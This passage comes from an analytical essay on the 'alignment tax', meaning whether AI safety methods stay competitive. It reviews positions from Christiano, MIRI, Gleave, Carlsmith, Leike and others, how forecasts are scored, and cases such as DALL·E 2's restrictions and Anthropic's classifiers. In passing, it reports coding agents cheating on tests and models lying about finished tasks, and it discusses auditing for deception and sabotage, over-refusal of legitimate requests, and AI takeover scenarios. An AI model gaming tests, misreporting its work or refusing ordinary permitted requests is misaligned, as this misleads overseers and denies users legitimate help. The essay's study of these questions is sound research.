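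One of the eleven proposals is to train AI agents by trial and error in a complex environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, and then inspect them for signs of deception. This could be far more expensive than training a language model on text, especially if the environment is hard to simulate. But if language models alone can't do anything powerful, it doesn't matter that they are cheaper to train. Another proposal, imitative amplification, trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's own help, and repeats the process as the model improves. Hubinger expected it to be competitive to train for tasks like general decision-making but not for fine motor control. The finished system's performance would depend on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones, or whether some problems require flashes of insight that a large group can't reproduce.

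Nearly all of these assessments depend on facts that nobody knew in 2020, which supports Christiano's claim that it is hard to say how uncompetitive a proposal will be. Imitative amplification fails his strict definition as soon as it falls behind at any important task, but it may pass Hubinger's looser one if most of the economic value of AI comes from mental work. Hubinger's definition gives a more useful result, though reaching it requires predicting the economy. Training competitiveness also depends on how large a lead the team has.

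Two months earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had divided competitiveness into performance, cost and date. An aligned system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if people can build it as soon or nearly as soon. It then describes three hypothetical futures in which these matter to different degrees.

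In one scenario, a single AI system improves so fast that its owners gain decisive power over everyone else. The completion date matters most, so a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In a second scenario, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, so cost and performance matter and the completion date hardly does. In a third, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the side with the best AI advisers wins, regardless of what they cost.

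The same alignment method can do well in one of these futures and badly in another. Kokotajlo thought that training the best available AI to have human values would sacrifice little performance but take a long time to get right, so it would suit the gradual future. Iterated amplification, which includes imitative amplification, would be ready sooner but would be more expensive and less capable. Those drawbacks might not matter in the sudden future, where the first project to come close could attract enormous investment. A third approach modifies AI systems to avoid having large effects on the world. Such systems might compete well in an ordinary economy, but they would be poor advisers to a government in a struggle for power, because that role requires having an impact. He called these judgments "mere hot takes", and they mainly illustrate how the distinctions work.

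To judge whether a method is competitive enough, a researcher has to predict what kind of competition is coming, unless the method matches its rivals in performance, cost and date. Christiano's strict definition comes close to requiring a match on all three. It is harder to satisfy than any one of Kokotajlo's categories, but researchers can apply it without making that prediction.

Kokotajlo also described a disadvantage of aligned AI that no alignment method can remove. Even if aligning a system added no expense and did not reduce its performance, some unaligned AI would cut ethical corners that aligned AI would not. Under extremely intense economic competition, systems that devote no resources to art, philosophy or leisure might gradually displace those that do. He thought the gains from such sacrifices might be small, in which case they would matter only under extreme competition. But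 if they are large, aligned systems would lose ground because of what they value, even if researchers met the design constraint perfectly.

### Methods that developers would want anyway

At the end of 2025, Adam Gleave of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI proposed a more demanding version of the constraint. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025), he told researchers that their techniques should be so good that everyone would want to use them. His example was RLHF (training on human judgments), which no law requires, but a company that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage. By this standard, a safety method should have a negative alignment tax, whereas Christiano asked only that the tax shrink.

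Gleave's reasoning was closer to the forecast than to reason A. The number of developers at or near the frontier was growing, they were spread across several countries, and no widespread international regulation bound them. For risks such as misuse, he said, the world is only as safe as the least safe model, because criminals will choose the one that is easiest to abuse. A safety method that only the most careful companies adopt gives limited protection against such misuse. If governments did agree on binding rules, his argument for the strict standard would be much weaker, but Christiano's point about overoptimistic researchers would be unaffected.

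Gleave's standard is easier to meet for some risks than for others. Companies have worked hard to stop coding agents from cheating on software tests, because an agent that cheats is a worse product, although his engineers still often saw agents cheat. Customers have less to gain from safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of them will never ask for such help, and a safeguard that sometimes blocks a legitimate biology question makes the product slightly worse. Researchers who worked only on methods that improve the product might therefore neglect some of the most serious dangers.

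Gleave also pointed out that customers often can't tell which models are safer. He thought many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about whether it had finished a task, but they have no easy way to compare models on this. Researchers could make an honest model more competitive by measuring and publishing such differences, without making it cheaper to build.

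## Views that accept one reading and reject the other

Neither the forecast nor the design constraint follows from the other. Someone who is sure a town will never pay for an expensive bridge may ask the engineers for a cheaper one, but could instead run a ferry or persuade the county to pay. An engineer may also prefer cheap bridges in a town that could afford expensive ones. People can accept both readings, either one alone, or neither. Each of these four positions has a defender, though two of the defenders fit their positions only loosely.

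Christiano accepts both readings, but with more doubt than his early essays suggest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he listed several ways in which AI might still turn out well. The alignment problem might not be real, people might cope with it as they went along, or researchers might solve it in theory first. People might also decline to build AI that would destroy what they value, which would be an exception to the forecast. If he learned that no method could perfectly align arbitrarily capable AI, he would want to know how close the best methods came, because a slightly imperfect method might be good enough.

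Two kinds of observation would count against him. Developers who are level with their rivals might keep using safety methods that put them at a large disadvantage year after year, which would undermine the forecast. Or researchers might search for a long time and find neither a method that keeps the disadvantage small nor a reason why none exists, which would undermine the constraint. According to AI Impacts, he cares more than MIRI about keeping aligned AI competitive, while MIRI is more willing to settle for AI with very narrow capabilities.

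### A long lead in place of a cheap method

MIRI's leaders accepted the forecast in an extreme form. According to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expected less careful groups to race ahead and destroy the world before careful ones could prevent it.

They also expected alignment to take a lot of time. The brainstorm, a list from July 2017, imagines a company called DeepAI that could have a self-improving system within a year if it ignored the consequences. Its engineers want an alarm for when the system thinks about certain subjects, but they can't read its thoughts, and they have to rebuild much of the system before any alarm will work. When they forbid it to think about deceiving people, it loses the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions. Outsiders can also trick or blackmail it, and hardening it takes many more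 months. The list's author warned that these examples were narrow, and that the real trouble would probably come earlier, when engineers could see that something was badly wrong but understood the system too poorly to fix it.

If care adds 50% to development time, as Yudkowsky estimated in 2017, a careful project needs three years to do what a reckless one does in two. It can still finish first if it starts more than a year ahead. The brainstorm's plan therefore requires a careful group with a lead of more than a year, including unpublished ideas, and security good enough to keep those ideas from leaking. Alignment methods that add little delay would help such a group, but the plan doesn't depend on them.

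*MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) reached a similar plan by working backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period to make its biggest decisions without haste. Somebody would first have to end the immediate danger of a catastrophic AI, probably with a new technology that an early AI system had helped develop. That system would need only a fairly small set of science and engineering skills. MIRI wanted its builders to leave out every other capability, because each one would make alignment harder, and to work extremely hard on aligning what remained.

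Such a system would be far from competitive by Christiano's definition, since it could do much less than the best AI that anyone could build. But it would need to succeed only once. Christiano's argument assumes that aligned AI must keep up with its rivals for as long as it has any, and MIRI rejected this assumption.

The institute's research followed the same logic. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization that people could understand and align, as an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI was not trying to beat existing machine learning on computing efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. He compared one possible result to interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates upper and lower bounds for each answer instead of a single approximation. Interval arithmetic doesn't make calculations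 faster, and people use it only when they need to know how large the error could be.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which would be safe to publish widely, or probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't easily tell in advance which kind it had found. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. Christiano's approach needs less secrecy, since a competitive alignment method does the most good when every developer has it.

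MIRI's strategy would fail if rivals regularly caught up within months, if ideas leaked, or if careful work took longer than any lead. If Christiano was right to expect close rivals, nobody would be a year ahead. He granted in an online discussion that the world might survive some uncompetitiveness if the leading developers invested in safety, roughly in line with the size of their lead. MIRI said in 2017 that no existing project met all its conditions. According to a commentator in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, MIRI later changed its plan. Its leaders thought catastrophe was about 99% likely and tried to stop AI research altogether, though they expected to fail. A universal halt doesn't require competitive alignment methods either, but it requires far more cooperation than a private lead.

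### Competition that rewards alignment

Will Rinehart (2026) reversed the forecast in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He agreed that AI companies were racing to release more capable models, but thought the race had also given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

Leike's main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic, where he led alignment work by then. Petri puts a model through long, realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and a second model scores the results. Leike said the scores were the first measure of alignment his team could work to improve. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, even though models were becoming more capable. Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

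Rinehart explained this with an idea from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people often learn only afterwards which precautions made them safer. Society has to search for safety by building things, testing them and correcting mistakes, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, companies that stopped building AI would also stop learning how to make it safe.

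Rinehart denies that a company gains by skimping on alignment. This doesn't quite contradict Christiano, who predicted what would happen to costly methods. If automated audits are cheap compared with a new model, Christiano's forecast also implies that companies will keep using them. The falling scores would count against the forecast only if the methods behind them were expensive, and Rinehart doesn't say what they cost.

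The evidence also doesn't show why companies improved their models. They may have wanted to win customers, but they may also have worried about regulators or wanted safer AI. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. If competition alone were enough to reward alignment, xAI should have improved its models too. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue through another tenfold increase in capability. His view would be harder to defend if misalignment rose with capability while competition stayed intense, or if companies that ignored the audits lost no customers.

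Rinehart sets no cost standard for research, although he comes close to the design constraint when he praises tools that racing companies want to use. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) had already proposed an explicit standard much like Gleave's, also with RLHF as the main example. It described the ideal method as one that would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it. It also suggested that researchers could give AI something like human empathy, so that it would consider other people's interests as part of its ordinary reasoning.

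The essay admits that RLHF probably won't work on much more capable systems, and that the robust methods it wants don't yet exist. In the comments, one reader objected that human raters usually reward a model both for being helpful and for avoiding harm. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and users often complain about refusals. RLHF as a whole may therefore have a negative tax while its safety component has a positive one. Another reader noted that if a company can improve its model more cheaply in some other way, the money it spends on alignment is still a cost.

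A third reader said that the average effect of alignment work on usefulness is a separate question from how much harder it is to build the nearest safe form of very powerful AI than the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work might improve today's products while dangerous AI remained much easier to build, so a reckless developer could still finish first. The essay's defenders accepted the distinction but replied that a method both safe enough and powerful enough would draw developers towards the safe form.

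*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines a tax as an investment in aligning future AI that a company expects to hurt its finances over the next 3 to 12 months, and a windfall as one it expects to help them. Companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so researchers can change companies' choices by finding new windfalls. Someone who takes this view can agree that companies drop whatever costs them money and still expect them to adopt safety methods. The view would be weaker if researchers found windfalls only for everyday faults, such as unhelpful answers, while protection against catastrophe remained expensive.

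### A goal that allows some loss

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, comes closest to rejecting both readings. He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent AI and can safely get its main benefits without a "loss of control", in which AI systems that nobody intended to seek power end up dominating the planet. This requires only "adequately competitive safety", meaning that the extra burden of safety is low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control. He doesn't require "fully competitive safety", the ability to keep pace with extremely incautious developers all the way to the most powerful AI possible.

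A 30% surcharge could therefore be adequate against a reckless developer with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, but hopeless against one with as much as they have. Carlsmith is also willing to get the benefits by slower or more expensive routes, such as narrow AI tools or systems only somewhat better than humans. If necessary, he would give up the main benefits for safety, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure".

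As for the forecast, Carlsmith thinks most developers have reason to keep control of their own AI, so an incautious one may change course after learning more about the danger, or after someone shares techniques that make caution easier. But he doesn't dismiss competition. By his definition, a developer could solve the alignment problem and still be too weak to stop more reckless rivals from causing a catastrophe soon afterwards.

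Carlsmith denies that a safety method is worth having only if developers who use it can match the most reckless one. If reckless developers repeatedly refused both the evidence and the techniques and then overtook careful ones, that would count against his view. Christiano's point about overoptimistic researchers is also a difficulty for him, because a researcher who calls a method adequate in advance has to predict both how much it will disadvantage the developers who use it and how strong their competition will be. Carlsmith could answer that he is defining success, and that researchers may still hold their daily work to a stricter standard.

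### Alignment research outside the market

Leike accepted the forecast for commercial products. But in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he thought an alignment tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. He thought researchers should share their progress freely because everyone benefits from better alignment.

How large a tax people could bear depends on how much alignment research is needed. Suppose each new model needs a fixed amount. If that research would cost 1% of the model's budget without the tax, a hundredfold tax would make it cost as much as the model itself. If it would cost 0.1%, the same tax would raise it to 10%. Leike added that the tax must not be much higher for each new generation of AI, or the costs will compound.

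Alternatively, researchers might need to find only one solution that works for all future AI. They would then need to raise enough money before it was too late. With $10 billion, they could afford a hundredfold tax on a discovery that would otherwise cost $50 million, because the total would be $5 billion, but not on one that would otherwise cost $500 million.

Leike thus denies that every aligned system has to compete. But he warned that if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very hard to coordinate. A performance tax can itself cause such a delay. With a hundredfold tax, a day's work takes more than three months unless researchers can get a hundred times as many computers and divide the work among them. Companies could also use those computers to train and run commercial products. If they regularly took computing power away from alignment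 research when rivals got close, the exception would look much weaker.

### Trade-offs that remain

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable. He compared them to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and the reverse at the other. More testing before release makes a system safer but uses staff and computers that could be working on the next one. A system that waits for human approval is slower than one that acts alone. Unrestricted access to the internet and money lets an AI do more good and more damage. A system that follows laws and customs very cautiously will miss some actions that would have worked well.

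He accepted much of the forecast, because he expected that, by default, some ambitious or desperate people would choose capability and eventually cause catastrophic accidents. But he thought researchers were wrong to reject a proposal just because it involved a trade-off. He would discard one only if the safe AI could never match the unsafe one, even with unlimited extra time and money, and was also too weak to do superhuman safety research. He thought any other proposal deserved consideration, and the lower its tax the better, which turns Christiano's standard into a matter of degree.

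Byrnes's example of testing suggests how he and Rinehart could both be right. Some testing improves a product because developers learn how their system behaves, but past a certain point it mostly takes resources from the next model. Testing may therefore help a company compete at first and hurt it later. Byrnes denies that research can eliminate this tradeoff. His claim would look doubtful if developers found that, in all his examples, the safest option also produced the most capable system.

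A commenter objected to Byrnes's rule that a lower alignment tax is always better, arguing that regulators need precautions they can enforce, so a burdensome precaution that inspectors can check may be more useful than an easy one they can't. Byrnes agreed that checking matters, but replied that under the same enforcement more people will accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%. Evading a rule can mean hiring lawyers, paying fines or moving abroad, and few people will do that to avoid a tiny tax.

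### From the forecast to the constraint

A short argument leads from the forecast to the design constraint. Developers drop safety methods that make their systems less competitive, and we want them to use safety methods, so researchers should aim for methods that keep those systems competitive.

The argument also assumes that researchers can find methods that are both competitive and effective. Otherwise, they may produce methods that every company adopts but that don't prevent a disaster. If only uncompetitive methods work, the forecast is a reason to require them by law or treaty, or to help a careful project gain a long lead. MIRI accepted the forecast and chose the second option.

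Developers may not adopt a working method even if it requires them to give up little. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that developers do not necessarily choose safety measures by how much safety they gain relative to what they give up, though this is commonly assumed. A company that chooses by habit or in response to public pressure might ignore a precaution that requires very little sacrifice.

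Christiano considered whether competitive methods that work might be impossible to find. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, the part of his 2017 essay that sets out the three properties, he replied that it is very hard to say in advance what is possible. Two years later, he told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. These answers support the weaker premise that competitive methods may exist and are worth looking for.

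Whether competitive methods are worth looking for depends on the alternative. Suppose researchers have a one-in-three chance of finding a competitive method that works, and developers would then adopt it with a probability of 90%. The overall chance of success is 30%. If work on an uncompetitive method has an 80% chance of producing something that works, but only a 20% chance of adoption after that, its overall chance of success is 16%. Looking for a competitive method is then the better choice, unless the chance of finding one is below about 18%. But if a treaty raised the uncompetitive method's chance of adoption to 40%, its overall chance of success would be 32%, slightly better than the competitive method's, even though the forecast would still hold wherever the treaty did not apply.

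## How the forecast could be scored

The last comparison between competitive and uncompetitive research used invented probabilities that developers would adopt each method. Figures like 90% and 20% would be reasonable if the forecast had a good record, but Christiano didn't state his prediction in a form that anyone can score as right or wrong.

### What a score requires

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a threshold that separates the event from a near miss, a probability, and a rule for deciding what happened. "There is an 80% chance that the airport's gauge will collect at least 10 millimeters of rain tomorrow" has all four, while "It will rain a lot soon" has none.

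The best-known score is the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the modern version, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes. If the gauge collects 10 millimeters, the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

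Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by saying something they didn't believe. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming to be certain of rain gives 0.30. Forecasters also score better if they give higher chances of rain on the days when it rains than on the days when it doesn't. Brier's own version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the scores. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19 on that version, while someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

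### What Christiano left open

Christiano did not give a year for his prediction or say what cost would be too high. His 1% surcharge and his sublinear criterion are standards for judging a method, not predictions of what companies will tolerate. He gave a probability for prosaic AI but not for developers dropping safety methods. He also did not explain what counts as dropping one, so it is unclear how to score a company that keeps a safety test but halves the time its staff have to run it.

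Leike came closer in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, because he gave a threshold of 10%. But he only said that such a tax "might" be prohibitive, so a company that kept a measure with a 10% tax for three years wouldn't prove him wrong. People also interpret words like "might" very differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment, which asked workshop participants what probability they would attach to a "fair chance" of success. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

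This is a common problem with old predictions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. In a master class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-founded Good Judgment, said he thought famous pundits had become skilled at appearing to make bold predictions without doing so, by leaving out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood.

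That would be an unkind description of Christiano, who was explaining his choice of research problem and hedged openly. According to AI Impacts, he also named some things that could change his mind, including how institutions solve problems like AI safety, whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight, and how much progress alignment research makes. All of these can be observed, but the list has no dates or amounts.

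The remaining prediction is only directional: the more a safety method costs, the more likely developers are to drop it. One can check this against events, but it is weak, since almost anyone who has worked to a budget would predict the same.

### When the condition never comes about

The forecast is also conditional, since it concerns what developers will do if a safety method is costly and no common rule binds their rivals. If that condition is never met, the forecast should be left unscored, just as bookmakers return the stakes when a football match is cancelled. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, but scoring forecasts that way would let anyone build up a perfect record by choosing conditions that will never be met.

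Christiano's advice makes the forecast's condition less likely to be met. He wanted researchers to aim for alignment methods that keep AI systems competitive, and the more of them do so, the fewer uncompetitive methods companies have to accept or refuse. If every researcher followed this advice successfully, every company might use competitive methods and be safe. The design constraint would then have served its purpose, but the forecast would be void because nobody would find out what companies would have done with uncompetitive methods. The other half of the condition, unrestrained competition, could also go unmet. If governments believed the forecast and bound all the main developers to a common standard, what happened to uncompetitive methods under that standard would not show what happens to them under unrestrained competition.

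Selection is a related problem, because if nobody builds a method, there is no record of companies refusing it. Suppose researchers have twenty ideas for safety methods, ten cheap and ten expensive. They develop all the cheap ones, and companies adopt nine. Researchers abandon nine of the expensive ones because they expect no company to want them at that cost, but one unusually careful company develops the tenth for itself and adopts it. Cost stopped nine ideas from being developed, but someone who looks only at finished methods will find that companies adopted 90% of the cheap ones and 100% of the expensive ones, and may conclude that cost doesn't matter.

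The record can also mislead in the other direction. Newspapers report it when a company abandons a public promise, but usually not when one quietly keeps paying for a precaution, so a list of cases drawn from newspapers will contain too many broken promises.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers who avoid expensive methods because they believe the forecast are reacting to a prediction, a kind of behavior social scientists have long studied. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described a solvent bank that fails because its depositors hear it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior in a way that keeps it from coming true. Neither happens in astronomy, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

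Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, traces academic interest in the idea to the biblical story of Jonah, who predicted that Nineveh would be destroyed. Its inhabitants repented, and the city survived. A scorer who looked only at the outcome would mark Jonah wrong, although he may have been right about what would have happened without the warning. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes the general point that events may falsify a correct prediction if it is self-defeating and confirm a false one if it is self-fulfilling.

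The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a published prediction can be correct if people will react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of their answer. Let R(P) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes the prediction P. The prediction comes true if R(P) = P. Such a P always exists if the outcome stays within the range of possible predictions and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

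Suppose companies would drop 80% of costly safety methods if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast alarms people enough to reduce the share dropped by 0.6 points. If P is the published forecast, the percentage dropped is R(P) = 80 − 0.6P. A forecaster who publishes the private estimate of 80% will look badly wrong because companies will drop only 32%, while one who publishes 50% will be exactly right.

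Suppose instead that governments ignore any forecast up to 60% but intervene if it is higher, and that intervention cuts the share of dropped methods from 80% to 20%. No single published number can then be correct, because any forecast up to 60% leads to a share of 80% and any higher one leads to 20%.

Later work has both weakened and strengthened the 1954 result. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must also know how far people will believe the prediction. By contrast, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster who can learn from many rounds and choose predictions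 partly at random can always match outcomes on average, even if R jumps.

In the example with governments, the forecaster could publish 60% two times out of three and slightly above 60% the rest of the time. Companies would then drop 80% of costly methods after each 60% forecast and 20% after the higher one, which averages 60%. The forecasts would be right on average, but each would miss by at least 20 percentage points. Perdomo warns that predictions of this kind can explain none of the variation in what happens. The transition to powerful AI is also unlikely to happen often enough for a forecaster to learn from it.

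Belief in Christiano's forecast could also help make it true. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". A company that drops a precaution because it expects its rivals to do so is a tracker. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. Merton thought that wars could start this way, when two nations arm against each other because each believes war is inevitable. A company that keeps a precaution because it expects nobody else to keep it would be a hermit. Nobody knows which kind is more common among AI developers, so it is unclear whether publishing the forecast makes it more or less likely to come true.

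### Yudkowsky's more precise proposition

Yudkowsky's 2017 estimate that alignment adds at least 50% or two years to a project, whichever is less, is easier to score because he stated it as a "votable proposition" and specified when it would be true. For the estimate to hold, an aligned project must take at least three years if the corner-cutting one takes two. The required delay grows with the length of the corner-cutting project until that reaches four years, and stays at two years for anything longer.

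Yudkowsky specified that the two projects have equal resources, that the aligned project has a chance of success above 25%, that the other project produces an unaligned superintelligence without limits, and that both follow paths people could reasonably take. The proposition concerns the ordinary case under these assumptions, so one lucky project wouldn't refute it.

Yudkowsky's claim is much better suited to scoring than the question of whether developers will drop costly methods, because it has a threshold and a baseline and doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on how companies react to reading it. It has no date, but it hardly needs one, because two projects can be compared once both have finished. Yudkowsky called the claim extremely probable but gave no number. If he meant 95%, his Brier score would be 0.0025 if he was right and 0.9025 if he was wrong.

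Still, nobody can settle the forecast yet, because neither project exists, and one of them would end with a system that nobody should build just to test a forecast. Real companies also differ in their ideas and computing power, so a difference in their finishing times could have many causes. Even if a project were finished, its outcome wouldn't be enough to tell whether its chance of success had been above 25%, since a project with a 10% chance sometimes succeeds and one with a 90% chance sometimes fails. Leike's nine months of alignment work on GPT-3 can't replace the missing comparison, because GPT-3 was far from the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind.

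His proposition also concerns a different part of the argument. If it is true, careful developers will face a long delay, and the condition in Christiano's forecast will hold where it matters most. Their response to the delay would still be unknown.

### Four tests

Narrower questions that can be answered from public events are more informative. The table gives a rule for deciding each test, and a case that fits neither of the last two columns is undecided.

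| Test | Question | Supports the forecast if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Does a developer that alone bears a costly safety measure drop or weaken it because of rivals? | It does so within a year, and the developer or reliable reporting gives competition as a reason | The measure is still in full force after a year, and a close rival still does without it |
| Gradient | Across safety measures, does adoption fall as cost rises? | Leading developers' adoption rate is at least 20 percentage points higher for the cheapest third of measures than for the most expensive third | The gap is close to zero, or adoption rises with cost |
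| Threshold | Are measures that cost more than 10% dropped or never adopted? | No leading developer keeps one for a year, except under a rule that also binds its main rivals | Two or more leading developers do |
| Coordination | Do costly measures last only where a rule binds the main rivals too? | Most measures under a common rule last a year, and most that a developer bears alone do not | Measures that a developer bears alone last about as often |

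A measure counts as costly here if it takes at least 10% of the computing, revenue or development time of the product it protects, or if the developer gives up a release or a major contract for it. A close rival is one that could offer a comparable model within about six months. The year and the percentages are somewhat arbitrary because the original forecast gives no figures. It matters more that people set them before looking at the cases. Most of the cases are either safety measures that single companies have kept or dropped, or attempts in 2026 to slow down by agreement.

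The unilateral test is the most direct, but it depends on knowing a company's motives. A company may blame competition for dropping a measure that never worked, or give a nobler reason when it was worried about a rival. Changes in wording matter too, because a company that rewrites a promise to apply only if rivals do the same has weakened it, even if nothing changes in practice that year.

The test also covers only part of Christiano's argument. In the earlier example of ten companies, nine kept their restrictions and lost most of their influence. If a developer keeps a measure that makes it less competitive and falls from first place to fifth, that would count against the prediction about behavior but support his worry about who ends up building the most powerful systems. Anyone applying the test should therefore also record how the developer's position changed.

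The gradient test is the easiest for the forecast to pass, because people buy less of most things when the price goes up, and Leike expected companies to avoid costly alignment methods even without competitors. A better version would test whether adoption falls faster with cost among companies that have close rivals than among those that don't. The test is also the most vulnerable to selection bias, so the list of measures has to include proposals that nobody adopted. It should also compare measures that address the same danger, since a cheap spam filter and an expensive defense against bioweapons may differ in adoption for reasons unrelated to cost.

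The threshold test needs to specify what the 10% is a percentage of. If computing makes up 40% of the price of an AI service, a safeguard that needs 10% more computing raises the price by only 4%. Leike's argument about customers switching suppliers concerns the price. The figure should also account for any benefit, because a method that adds 15% to the computing bill and attracts 20% more customers isn't a burden.

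The coordination test might help neither side much, because costly measures might fail both when a company bears them alone and when a common rule covers everyone. Christiano would then have been right about the pressure, but hopes of relieving it by agreement would look worse. The test also reuses the cases from the unilateral test, so counting a single broken promise as two pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

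### How much a case should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change by comparing how likely an event would be if the forecast were true with how likely it would be if the forecast were false. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose someone thinks the forecast has a 50% chance of being true, and then a company adopts a cheap safety method. If the forecast is true, this had a probability of perhaps 0.95, because a cheap method hardly affects the company's position. If it is false, the probability is still about 0.90, because most companies like cheap safety. The new probability that the forecast is true is

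(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Now suppose instead that a company keeps a costly measure for a year while its rivals do not. This might have a probability of 0.2 if the forecast is true and 0.6 if it is false. The same calculation gives 0.1 / 0.4, so belief in the forecast falls from 50% to 25%. If the company had dropped the measure because of its rivals, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, belief would have risen to 67%.

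The result for the costly measure depends on how quickly one expects companies to give in to pressure. Someone who expects this to take several years might give a measure a 0.5 chance of lasting one year even if the forecast is true. If the measure does last the year, their belief in the forecast falls only to 45%, and a longer test would be more informative.

With the original figures, if one company alone kept a safety measure that made it less competitive, it would take about twenty adoptions of methods with little competitive disadvantage to offset that evidence. Twenty would be enough only if each adoption were independent evidence, which is rarely the case. If ten companies adopt the same method because it improves their products, the tenth adoption adds almost nothing to the first. RLHF is the favorite example of people who hope for a negative alignment tax, and it supports that hope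 well. But companies would have adopted it whether or not they were willing to sacrifice competitiveness for safety, so its spread is hardly any evidence about the forecast.

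## Safety costs that single companies have kept or dropped

### Stricter limits on DALL·E 2

When OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it put users on a waiting list and barred them from requesting sexual, violent or political pictures. They also couldn't upload photographs of real people's faces for editing. Two rivals, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, opened to the public that summer with fewer restrictions. People used Midjourney through the chat service Discord, and they could download Stable Diffusion for free and run and alter it on their own computers.

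In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike counted DALL·E 2's limits as a performance tax because they made the product worse at some legitimate tasks. For example, the ban on violence could stop a teacher from getting a picture of a medieval battle. He acknowledged that the rivals' greater popularity may have had other causes. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free, while OpenAI charged for images beyond a small monthly allowance. To measure the effect of the limits, OpenAI would have had to offer the same product at the same price with and without them.

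In September 2022, about a month after Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL·E and let people upload faces. It gave better safety systems as the reason and didn't mention competitors. It kept the bans on sexual and violent images, and a year later it programmed DALL·E 3 to refuse requests for public figures by name.

The timing fits the forecast, but OpenAI would probably have ended the waiting list at some point anyway. The case is at most weak support for the forecast, because the waiting list had no known cost and there is no evidence that competition led OpenAI to end it.

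### Anthropic's classifiers

The safety costs are much clearer for a safeguard that Anthropic's researchers described in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its classifiers are separate models that check what a user writes and what the chatbot answers, and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and harmless subjects. The examples of harmless subjects affect the safety cost because the classifiers learn from them what not to block. In preliminary experiments, the researchers reduced false alarms by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had blocked too often.

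The system needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. The computing overhead is more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive, but it would add only about 9.5% to the price if computing is again 40% of what a customer pays.

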